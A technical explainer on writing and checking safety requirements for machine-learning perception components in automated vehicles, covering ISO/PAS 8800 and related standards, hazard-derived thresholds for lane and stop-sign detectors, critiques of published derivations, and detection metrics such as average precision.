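# Safety requirements for machine-learning components in automated driving: data, performance, error detection and how they are checked

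## What a safety concept for a learned component contains

A safety concept is the set of requirements for keeping the errors of a vehicle component from injuring anyone, together with the measures for meeting them. For most automotive software, these requirements describe what the code has to do. Automated vehicles also use neural networks that learn their function from data rather than being programmed directly, for example to detect pedestrians, lane markings, traffic signs and other vehicles. Engineers collect many thousands of camera images, people label them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels closely enough. A safety concept for such a detector has to state how well it must perform and on which roads, what data its developers may use to build and test it, what it must not do, how the vehicle notices its errors, and what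 the vehicle does then.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

Hawkins (2025) describes a component that recognises traffic signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by BSI, the British standards body. As the car approaches a stop sign at a junction, its camera delivers a stream of frames. A pre-processing step evens out the light level, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame, and may reject a frame that is too dark or that shows damage to the camera. The neural network then outputs a bounding box (a rectangle, stored as the coordinates of its corners) and a label, in this case "stop sign", for each object it detects. An object database combines the result with earlier frames and other sources of information, and stores an estimate of the sign's position relative to the car. Decision software reads the database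 and commands the brakes once enough frames agree.

The ML model is the trained network alone. The ML component also includes the steps just before and after the model, so a bug in the image-resizing code is a component error even if the network works as trained. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of roads, weather, light, traffic and speeds in which the system is meant to drive. A detector for a motorway-only system may never need to recognise a stop sign, while one for British towns has to recognise British signs in drizzle.

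Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define a hazard as an event or state of the system, such as following another vehicle too closely, that can cause a crash. Missing a sign in one frame is not yet a hazard in this sense, because the component has another chance to detect it in the next frame. Missing it in so many consecutive frames that the car enters the junction without braking creates a hazard. Detecting a sign that does not exist also creates one if the car brakes, because another vehicle could hit it from behind.

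Engineers count both errors on test images. Suppose the images contain 1,000 stop signs. The detector finds 950 of them (true positives), misses 50 (false negatives) and reports 25 signs where there are none (false positives). Two ratios summarise the result:

- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 950 / 1,000 = 95%
- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 950 / 975 ≈ 97.4%

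A true negative is a place without a sign where the detector correctly reports nothing. There is no natural way to count such places in an image, so neither ratio uses them. Both ratios also depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the component discards a box. Raising the threshold removes phantom signs but also loses some real ones. The threshold used in the vehicle is called the operating point, and a recall figure means little for safety unless the testers measured it at that threshold.

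The safety concept must also define when a predicted box counts as a hit. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box shares with the hand-drawn one, divided by the total area the two cover. If the hand-drawn box is a square of 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted box has the same size but lies 10 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels, the total area is 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.6. This prediction is a true positive if the threshold is 0.5, but counts as both a miss and a false detection if the threshold is 0.7.

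### Why nobody can write down "pedestrian"

With ordinary software, a tester can compare the code with a specification. Salay and Czarnecki, building on work by Spanfelner and colleagues, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules can supply only part of it. A pedestrian is a person on foot, but the specification would also have to say whether a person pushing a bicycle, a child in a pram or a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole counts. Even a complete list of such rules would be in words, whereas the component receives pixels. People learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples, which is why developers turned to machine learning for perception.

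The labelled images therefore stand in for part of the specification, and Salay and Czarnecki consider them a poor substitute. A specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a training set is finite, may not represent the road, and tends to hold few of the rare situations that matter most for safety. Successful training does not count as verification either, because training fits the model to those same examples. Instructions to labelling staff are also safety decisions. If labellers skip pedestrians who are half hidden behind parked cars, the network learns to ignore them, and the mistake cannot be found in any line of code.

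Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how a missing specification affects the use of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics and software. The standard's part on software contains 83 methods, from coding guidelines to integration tests. The two researchers took the methods for verification and for testing, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and calculated the share that remains usable. Without a specification, about half of each group remains (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). With a specification but a model that nobody can read, as with neural networks, the share is 0.97 for testing but only 0.26 for verification. These scores don't measure how many dangerous errors the remaining methods would find. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, raised this objection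 to a related estimate from the same research group.

Radlak and colleagues mapped the activities of machine learning onto the documents, or work products, that ISO 26262 already requires, from the first description of a function to its final validation. They used a lane detector as the example and started at the concept phase, whereas Salay and Czarnecki had kept to the software part. Radlak and colleagues saw no need for a separate standard on machine learning, because it would take a long time to negotiate and might contradict the standards already in use. However, IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 descends, explicitly advised against artificial intelligence.

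Radlak and colleagues got only part of what they wanted. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a separate document, but it works by amending the existing standards, much as they had wanted. It is now the place to start for anyone writing safety requirements for machine-learning components. One of its annexes is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, which Salay and Czarnecki had also done six years earlier.

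### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A car could drive past a stop sign because a memory cell in its processor has flipped and corrupted the network's output. It could also do so when its hardware and code work as designed, because low sun behind the sign washes out the image and the network does not detect the sign.

A flipped memory cell and a programming mistake are both faults, which ISO 26262 covers. Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazardous event by the severity of the possible injury (S0 to S3), by how often the car is in a situation where the event matters (exposure, E1 to E4) and by how well people can still avert the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, where D calls for the most rigorous development. Combinations below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and need no special safety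 process. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which the level depends on the sum of the class numbers, from S1, E1 and C1 upward: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower is QM.

Glare from the low sun is a triggering condition that exposes a functional insufficiency, a weakness of the intended function itself. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, their triggering conditions and foreseeable misuse under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Hardware diagnostics do not help here because nothing in the car has broken. Hawkins's example covers only errors of this kind and assumes that other work handles hardware and platform faults.

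A harmless rating (QM) under ISO 26262 therefore does not clear a learned component. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. If the perception software wrongly reports that the road is suitable, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering. Their fault analysis rated this unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. Their analysis under ISO 21448 rated its severity S2, which includes life-threatening injuries, and its controllability C2. The example shows that a QM rating covers faults but not insufficiencies. It does not establish how dangerous the function is, because they assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk is above the acceptable level.

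### How the standards fit together

ISO sells the 172-page text of ISO/PAS 8800 for 227 Swiss francs, although PAS stands for "publicly available specification". The contents list and the introduction are free, and Hawkins reports the objectives and many of the binding requirements of several clauses. A reader without the full text has to rely on these and on research papers that paraphrase it.

According to its introduction, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) handles AI malfunctions by tailoring or extending clauses of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies by extending the concepts of ISO 21448. It adds a causal model to those concepts, which engineers use to trace an unsafe output back to its sources and to derive requirements and countermeasures.

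| Document | Subject | Relation to ISO/PAS 8800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Tailored or extended for AI elements |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Tailored or extended for AI elements |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of automated driving systems | Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to those systems |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, in any industry | Supplies general concepts, adapted to road vehicles |

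ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing safety standards can be applied to them. Those standards are sufficient for Class I, and for some simple AI in a car, ISO 26262 alone is enough. The requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 do not include these classes, but engineers may use the usage levels that accompany them in the technical report when eliciting requirements. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 was published.

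Which documents apply depends on the function. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that estimates the charge of a battery. The function has no complex sensors, so ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were enough. A camera-based detector needs ISO 21448 as well. Different documents can also apply within one component. Conventional pre-processing code stays under ISO 26262 even where it feeds a network, while the model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. In ISO/PAS 8800, an "AI system" contains one or more "AI components", each of which is a model or a processing step before or after it. The ML component therefore corresponds roughly to the "AI system" rather than to an "AI component", and the terms are easy to confuse.

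### The life cycle, clause by clause

The substantive clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 are 5 to 15. Clause 5 covers conformity, and clause 6 places AI within vehicle safety engineering and describes the chain from root cause to error to failure. Clause 7 covers safety management, including the reference life cycle. Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, the structured case that the requirements are right and that the component meets them. This argument comes early in the document because a project is meant to build it alongside the component.

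Engineering begins in clause 9, where engineers take the component's requirements from the vehicle-level safety analysis and refine them into statements that a developer can build to and a tester can check. They also refine the description of the input space, meaning the conditions and data formats that the component will meet. Hawkins reports that every refined requirement must trace back to a higher-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause or trigger of an insufficiency.

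Clause 10 then covers the choice of AI technology and architecture, which the developers have to justify, and clause 11 covers the datasets, which have their own life cycle from safety analysis to maintenance. Clause 12 covers verification and validation. Developers first test the components that can run alone, then test the integrated system, and finally check that the vehicle-level requirements hold once the system is in its surroundings. Clause 13 contains the safety analysis of the remaining errors. Clause 14 covers operation, including field data, re-evaluation of the argument, and retraining and re-approval where necessary. Clause 15 deals with how far developers can trust the frameworks and tools they used to build the model.

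Engineers repeat the numbered steps, using test results and safety analysis to revise the requirements, the data or the design. Feedback can also extend beyond the component to the surrounding system. If a detector meets its requirement in clear weather but not in dense fog, its developers must identify that limit and report it to the people responsible for the surrounding system, who can add a second sensor or exclude dense fog from the ODD. Skoglund and colleagues describe the same feedback where suitable training data are hard to find or the evidence is insufficient.

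### What the specification leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how well a detector must perform. According to its introduction, applications differ too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low remaining risk. It has a clause on metrics and thresholds and an annex of typical performance measures, but each project has to choose and justify its own values. Hawkins requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but that figure applies only to the example it was written for. Hazard and risk analysis is also outside the document's scope and stays at the vehicle level, under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083. Engineers need to finish that analysis before they use ISO/PAS 8800, because it provides the safety requirements they will refine.

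The missing numbers have drawn criticism. In September 2026 the Chinese broadcaster CRI (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, reported a new standards project led by China, with a joint project leader from the United States. The stated reason for the project is that current international standards contain only general principles. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, named a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then divide among AI subsystems and scenarios. At ten frames per second, 10,000 hours is 360 million frames. Hawkins's example allows a miss in one in twenty relevant frames. The two figures are compatible, since a single missed frame seldom matters, but connecting them takes a long chain of reasoning that a target for the whole vehicle does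 not supply. The report does not give the planned standard's reference number, so the standard's relation to ISO's own revision is unclear.

That revision has begun. ISO has listed the 2024 edition as due for revision since 10 February 2026. It dropped a first plan to split the edition into two parts of the same rank and instead registered two projects for full International Standards on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements and the life cycle, independent of any particular AI technology, and later parts can refine these for machine learning. Both projects are newly registered, so the 2024 edition remains the one to use. According to the German standards body, DIN, two companion reports were started on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO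 PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) describe them only as projects. The report on metrics may eventually narrow the gap criticized in CRI's article.

### The order of writing

Performance requirements come first because the others depend on them. Each specifies a measure, a threshold and the conditions under which the component must reach it, including how much rain, fog or glare it must withstand. One example is Hawkins's requirement of 95% of frames within 80 metres.

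Data requirements come next. Hawkins describes them as an encoding of the performance and robustness requirements. For example, if the detector has to work in heavy rain, the datasets must contain stop signs in heavy rain. An engineer who writes the data requirements before the other two has no basis for deciding what the images should show.

A component can have good average scores on good data and still behave in unwanted ways, such as reading an advertising board as a stop sign. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires verification to provide evidence that the component meets its requirements and confidence that it has no unintended functionality. Engineers have to write down what the component must not do, precisely enough that a test can detect a violation.

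Some errors will remain despite these measures, so the next requirements cover detecting them during driving. A runtime monitor is a function that checks whether an input or output of the component can be trusted. The pre-processing step that rejects a frame with dead pixels is a simple example. Detecting an error does not by itself prevent harm, so mitigation requirements state how the vehicle responds to a rejected frame or a doubtful output, for instance by relying on another sensor or moving to a safe state. They also state how the rest of the system limits the harm from an error that no monitor has caught.

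## Deriving the component's requirements from vehicle hazards

A detection rate counts as a safety requirement only if engineers can trace it back to an accident it helps prevent. They start from a hazard, set a target for the whole vehicle and give perception a share of that target. They then turn that share into a requirement on the ML component, and then into one on the ML model inside it. According to *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, researchers rarely justify the last step in a way that others can follow.

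In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) work through every step of the derivation for a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. Hawkins also wrote the BSI stop-sign example. The case study's procedure is worth copying, but recalculation shows that several of its thresholds are wrong, and others writing requirements could easily make the same mistakes.

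### From lane departure to lane detector

The first step is hazard analysis. For a generic lane-centring system, researchers working for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, combined three hazard analysis methods to derive five vehicle-level safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional requirements. Shahbeigi and colleagues focus on a single hazard, in which the car leaves its lane unintentionally or collides with something.

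Setting the vehicle-level target requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list the principles ISO 21448 offers for this decision. One is that the new function must be at least as good as what it replaces, which may be a competent human driver. Another is that its benefits must outweigh any risks it introduces. Neither can be turned into a number without data on how often existing drivers or systems fail. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the car's whole outline to stay within the safe drivable area in all ODD conditions, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. This limit is 10,000 times stricter than the rate Li Bo named for the planned Chinese-led standard.

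A learned lane detector finds the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. It drives at a constant 31 metres per second. The error in the tracker's estimate must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The allowed probability of perception failing this requirement is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, just under half the vehicle's allowance. When the detector finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds. A later requirement limits the frames without a detection to fewer than 94, which suggests that the camera runs at 100 frames per second. If so, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, and the car travels 44 metres in that time.

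At the next level, Shahbeigi and colleagues write four requirements for the ML component. The first carries over the tolerance of 0.66 metres. The other three limit phantom markings, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection. They note that errors of the same type are not equally dangerous. A phantom marking closer to the car than the real one shifts the computed lane centre and can steer the car out of its lane. They rate a phantom marking further out than the real one as less critical.

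### A template for component requirements

Conventionally, this detector would be required to pass the lane markings' positions to the tracker whenever the markings are visible. A detector that passes on wrong positions half the time would arguably meet that requirement. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore use a template with eight elements. The right-hand column below shows the template filled in with the figures from their case.

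| Element | What the writer states | Lane-centring case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | Highway in sunshine |
| Condition | The situation in which it applies | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the output | Lateral displacement error |
| Relation | How the metric compares with the criterion | Must not exceed |
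| Acceptance criterion | The threshold | 0.66 m |
| Number of inputs | The frames over which the tester judges it | More than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | How certain the claim must be | Left for later work |

The number of inputs is the easiest element for writers to leave out, but it decides almost everything in this case. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe the confidence element both as how often the condition must hold, such as at least 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement, which is a different quantity. A project should choose one meaning. Statistical confidence in the test result is more useful, because the probability of failure already covers how often the component may fail.

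The template extends that of FRET, a NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in restricted English that software can turn into logic. Shahbeigi and colleagues extended it because FRET's designers had deterministic components in mind. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) has since added probabilities to FRET's language and translates the results into formulas automatically. The logic in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) can express requirements that span several frames, for instance that a car approaching in the current frame must also have existed in the previous one.

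### From the component to the model

A developer cannot train a network on "143 consecutive frames" directly, so Shahbeigi and colleagues translate the component's requirements into four thresholds for the model:

- accuracy, the share of all frames that the model classifies correctly, of at least 0.889
- recall above 0.910
- precision above 0.995
- a mean squared error below 0.66 metres for correctly detected markings

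Shahbeigi and colleagues obtain the accuracy figure in two stages. Consecutive frames look alike, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely. They represent this with a failure probability that starts at p and grows by 5% with every frame. The probability of failing in all 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, about an eighth of the number they allocate to perception. They calculate that p must therefore be below 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then lower the requirement to 0.889, citing mitigations elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation.

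They do not print the formula behind 0.027, but multiplying the growing probabilities reproduces it:

p × (p × 1.05) × (p × 1.05²) × … × (p × 1.05¹⁴²) = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≈ 0.027

Some of these factors exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The 75th is 0.998, the 76th is 1.05 and the last is about 27. The 68 factors above 1 inflate the product, which makes the calculated p too small. If each factor is capped at 1, the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.24, or an accuracy of 0.76. Shahbeigi and colleagues also assume the growth rate and cite no measurement for it. At 10% per frame instead of 5%, the corrected calculation gives p ≈ 0.14.

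Shahbeigi and colleagues finally choose an accuracy of 0.889, which allows an error rate of 0.111, four times the bound they had derived. Their uncorrected formula converts this rate into a probability of about 10⁷⁸, although a probability cannot exceed 1. With the corrected formula, 0.889 is stricter than necessary. Neither result justifies the choice, because they do not specify which mitigations they counted or how much each contributes. Using validation results to set the threshold also bases the requirement on what the model can do instead of deriving it from the vehicle hazard.

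For the limit of 94 frames without a detection, they obtain a maximum rate of 0.798 per frame. This figure is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so here they treat the frames as independent, which is incompatible with another assumption they make about the same video in the same derivation.

The recall and precision requirements are supposed to follow from the bounds of 0.027 and 0.798. But these bounds alone permit a recall as low as 0.882 and a precision as low as 0.866, so the required recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 must rest on a further choice that Shahbeigi and colleagues do not explain. These two thresholds also make the accuracy requirement of 0.889 redundant, because any model that meets them will exceed it. With 1,000 correct detections, a recall of 0.910 allows about 99 misses and a precision of 0.995 allows about 5 phantoms, which gives an accuracy of 1,000 / 1,104 ≈ 0.906. Correctly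 classified frames without markings can only raise that value.

The last threshold has the wrong unit, because the mean squared error of a distance in metres is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 m² corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66-metre tolerance. A limit of 0.66² ≈ 0.44 m² would match the tolerance, but it would still accept a model that is exact in nine frames and two metres off in the tenth, because its mean squared error is only 0.4 m². Counting the frames in which the error exceeds 0.66 metres would avoid both problems.

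The time units also don't match. Shahbeigi and colleagues state the limits for the vehicle and for perception per hour, but they apply 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to one run of 143 frames. An hour of video at 100 frames per second contains about 2,500 non-overlapping runs of that length. If each fails with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times the limit for perception as a whole.

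### How much depends on correlation

The arithmetic is easy to correct, but it is harder to decide how strongly errors in successive frames depend on each other. The table below shows the effect of changing only this assumed dependence, with the limit kept at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 frames. In the rows on persistence, an error in one frame continues into the next with a fixed probability.

| Assumption about successive frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame | Accuracy required |
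| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Probability grows by 5% per frame, up to 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Probability grows by 5% per frame, without limit (as published) | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| An error persists with probability 0.90 | 0.0019 | 0.998 |
| An error persists with probability 0.95 | 0.0000009 | 0.999999 |
| An error persists through all 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

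The permitted error rate varies by a factor of more than a billion, depending on whether errors are assumed to be independent. If they were, a lane detector that is wrong in six frames out of seven would be safe enough, which is not credible. Assuming independence also makes other mistakes harder to notice. For example, misreading 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ as an hourly limit makes the target for each run 2,500 times stricter, but the permitted rate under independence only falls from 0.86 to 0.82.

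The chosen accuracy of 0.889 can be tested in the same way. It meets the limit if error bursts average about 8 frames, but misses it by a factor of more than 100,000 if they average 20 frames, or a fifth of a second. The car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so a patch of worn paint or a reflection on wet asphalt could easily stay in view that long.

Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs make the network fail every time. They argue that developers have to eliminate such failures because no probability can cover them. If validation reveals one that testers can reproduce, the safety process has to start again. This rule is sound for failures that validation finds, but it gives no protection against those too rare to appear there, which are the ones a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour is supposed to cover.

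Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support the emphasis on bursts. A car followed another vehicle while its perception dropped detections. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection frequency up to about 75% and then stayed level. The length of the intervals without a detection had a much larger effect.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h and detects it with a laser scanner at ten frames per second. The tracker drops an object after 9 consecutive misses, and in the worst case a further 5 frames without braking make a collision unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. On test data, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames, and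 the upper end of a 99% confidence interval was 6.7%. If misses are independent between frames, a 6.7% miss rate gives a binomial probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per approach of at least 14 misses. Including crowded scenes raised the estimate to about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

The study's final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The study assumes an intersection every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. At 40 km/h, this means 80 approaches and 0.008 collisions an hour, or one collision in about 125 hours. This hourly rate is a cautious upper bound, since real intersections are often clear and not every set of 14 misses ends in a crash. The requirement should still state the unit of exposure, because a very small probability per frame can amount to a much larger one per hour.

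Salay and colleagues also point out that misses in successive frames are not always independent. If a vehicle has an unusual shape, a detector that misses it once will probably miss it in every frame. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is of this kind, the miss rate per frame rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which would hardly be noticeable in a test, but the risk per approach rises from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 1,000. They propose choosing, for each condition, the formula that relates errors in single frames to errors over a sequence. Rain may cause nearly independent errors, for example, while a car's reflective paint causes the same error in every frame.

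Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defends treating images as independent when setting a detector's requirements. His example system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, which Pai halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because a flight passes two signs on average. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. If the images are independent, a miss rate of 0.124 per image just meets the target, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. He concedes that consecutive images are not independent, but considers the assumption acceptable for writing the requirement if testers then verify the requirement on correlated image sequences.

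This defence holds only if the original target is also verified. A detector that always misses one sign in ten and always finds the other nine meets the required miss rate of 0.1 per image, but it fails at 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Pai keeps the limit per taxi operation among the requirements to be tested, and a test on real sequences would show that this detector fails it. If a project gives its developers and testers only the figure of 0.1, they have no requirement that rules the detector out.

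The same loss occurs in the lane-centring case, where the component's requirement specifies a run of 143 frames but the model's metrics (accuracy, recall and precision) have no time dimension. The limit on runs should remain a requirement that testers check on continuous recordings. The per-frame thresholds can then serve as training targets, listed with the assumed persistence of errors so that someone can measure it.

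### Partial domains

Correlation also depends on conditions, which is one reason to state requirements separately for different parts of the ODD. Shahbeigi and colleagues arrange the ODD as a tree of attributes such as scenery, weather and other road users. The thresholds above apply to their first partial domain, which has sunny weather. They form the next one by changing an attribute that affects the model, for instance from sun to rain, and continue until the partial domains together cover everything relevant. Robustness then means meeting the performance requirements in every partial domain, so it needs no separate type of requirement.

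Safety engineers, ML developers and experts on the road environment have to decide together which attributes matter. For example, road surface quality belongs in the tree because it affects lane detection, while air temperature may not belong there. They label the attributes they leave out and keep them in the ODD description, so that a reviewer can check whether anything is missing. If testing reveals a new influence, they update the tree and its requirements.

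Merging the partial domains can make untested combinations look covered. If a team has tested sun by day, rain by day and clear nights, the merged tree contains sun, rain, day and night, so it appears to cover rain at night, which nobody has tested. The team should keep a list of the tested combinations alongside the tree.

Separate requirements also prevent a large, easy domain from hiding a small, difficult one. Salay and colleagues split the approach to a stopped car into ordinary and crowded scenes, and weighted the failure probability of each by how often it occurs:

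0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴

The two weights add up to slightly more than 1 because both are upper bounds. Crowded scenes make up less than 5% of driving but contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk. The detector was no worse in crowds, where it missed 4.5% of vehicles, but the test set had only 67 crowded frames, so the upper confidence limit on the miss rate was 11%. A partial domain can therefore dominate the calculated risk merely because its test set is small.

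### Rewriting the stop-sign requirements

Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, determined by the vehicle-level analysis. His example does not give the number. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the car meets in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. He then considers how many detections the decision software needs and how far from the sign the car must start braking, and arrives at three requirements:

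- SR1: the component detects a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, it does not detect one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The derivation starts with missed signs, but SR1 is measured in frames. A detector that misses three out of 60 frames on each approach satisfies SR1 and will hardly ever cause a car to run a stop sign. If all signs appear in equally many frames, a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame but never detects the twentieth also satisfies SR1, yet it will fail to stop the car at one junction in twenty.

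SR1 also gives every frame the same weight, although the frames before the braking point matter most. A car that queues for half a minute with the sign in view adds 300 easy frames at ten frames per second. SR1 then permits 15 more misses, which could all occur while the car is still approaching at speed.

A version per sign needs a few assumptions. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis allows one missed sign in 100,000 miles and the car meets 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The permitted probability is then 1 in 10,000 per sign. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), braking comfortably at 2 m/s² takes 45 metres, so the system should have confirmed the sign 50 metres before reaching it. A camera with ten frames per second records 22 frames between 80 and 50 metres. If the decision software needs 10 detections, SR1 becomes:

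> This requirement applies when the car approaches a stop sign on its planned path at up to 30 mph, on dry urban roads in daylight. While the car is between 80 and 50 metres from the sign, the component shall report the sign in at least 10 frames, each time with the correct label and within 1.2 metres of its true position. The probability of failing to do so shall be at most 1 in 10,000 per sign, demonstrated with 95% confidence.

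This wording separates the two detectors. The one that misses one sign in twenty in every frame fails 500 times as often as the requirement allows. A detector with a recall of 80% would pass if its misses were independent, because the probability of 13 or more misses in 22 frames would then be about 6.5 in 100,000. Requiring detection in 95% of frames would reject this detector and accept the dangerous one that misses some signs completely.

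SR2 has a similar weakness, and its wording is ambiguous. The 99% could be a confidence score that the detector must not exceed where no sign exists. The more plausible reading allows false detections in up to 1% of frames, or up to 360 an hour at ten frames per second. These would do little harm if they were scattered over the hour, because the decision software needs matching detections in several frames. But if they all came from a few advertising boards, the car might brake at each one. A limit on false confirmations per 1,000 miles would reflect the hazard more closely.

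SR3 protects against assigning a sign to the wrong road, such as applying a motorway exit sign to traffic that stays on the motorway. It does not specify how often the position must be right. Taken literally, it rules out even one sign placed 1.3 metres off, but a tester might read it as a limit on the average error. The rewritten SR1 avoids this ambiguity for real signs by counting a badly placed detection as a miss. Hawkins instead combines all three requirements into one limit on mean average precision, a composite measure of recall, precision and box position. He notes that the developers still have to justify that this limit satisfies each requirement.

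Even when a requirement is set per sign, misses can be correlated across repeated approaches to the same sign. A trained network that no longer learns gives the same output for the same image, so a commuter's car may miss the same overgrown sign every morning. If testers drive past 100 signs 100 times each, they record 10,000 approaches but learn about only 100 signs. The requirement should specify that the probability applies across different signs, and the test should count each sign once for each condition.

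## Choosing performance measures and setting thresholds

A limit such as one missed stop sign in 10,000 is hard to use during development, because developers would need tens of thousands of signs to check each new version of a model. Instead, they compare versions using measures they can calculate from a few thousand labelled images. A requirement based on such a measure helps only if a detector that meets it is also likely to meet the original limit. Reaching a threshold for average precision, the most popular measure, does not show that a detector is likely to do so.

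### Standard measures and their blind spots

Average precision (AP) summarises a detector over all possible confidence thresholds. Testers sort its detections from the most to the least confident and recalculate precision and recall as they add each one. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Here Rₖ and Pₖ are the recall and precision after the first k detections. Suppose a test set contains five signs, and the detections in order of confidence are two hits, a phantom and two more hits. The detector misses the fifth sign. Each hit raises recall by 0.2, and the precision at the four hits is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so AP = 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) = 0.71. Benchmarks usually smooth the curve first, which changes the result slightly.

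Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for all object classes. A detector with an AP of 0.70 for stop signs and 0.96, 0.97 and 0.97 for three other signs has an mAP of 0.90, so a good mean can hide a weak class. AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a developer halves every score, AP stays the same, but a vehicle with a confidence threshold of 0.5 will detect almost nothing.

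Pedestrian researchers often plot two other quantities against each other:

- miss rate = 1 − recall
- false positives per image (FPPI) = false positives / number of images

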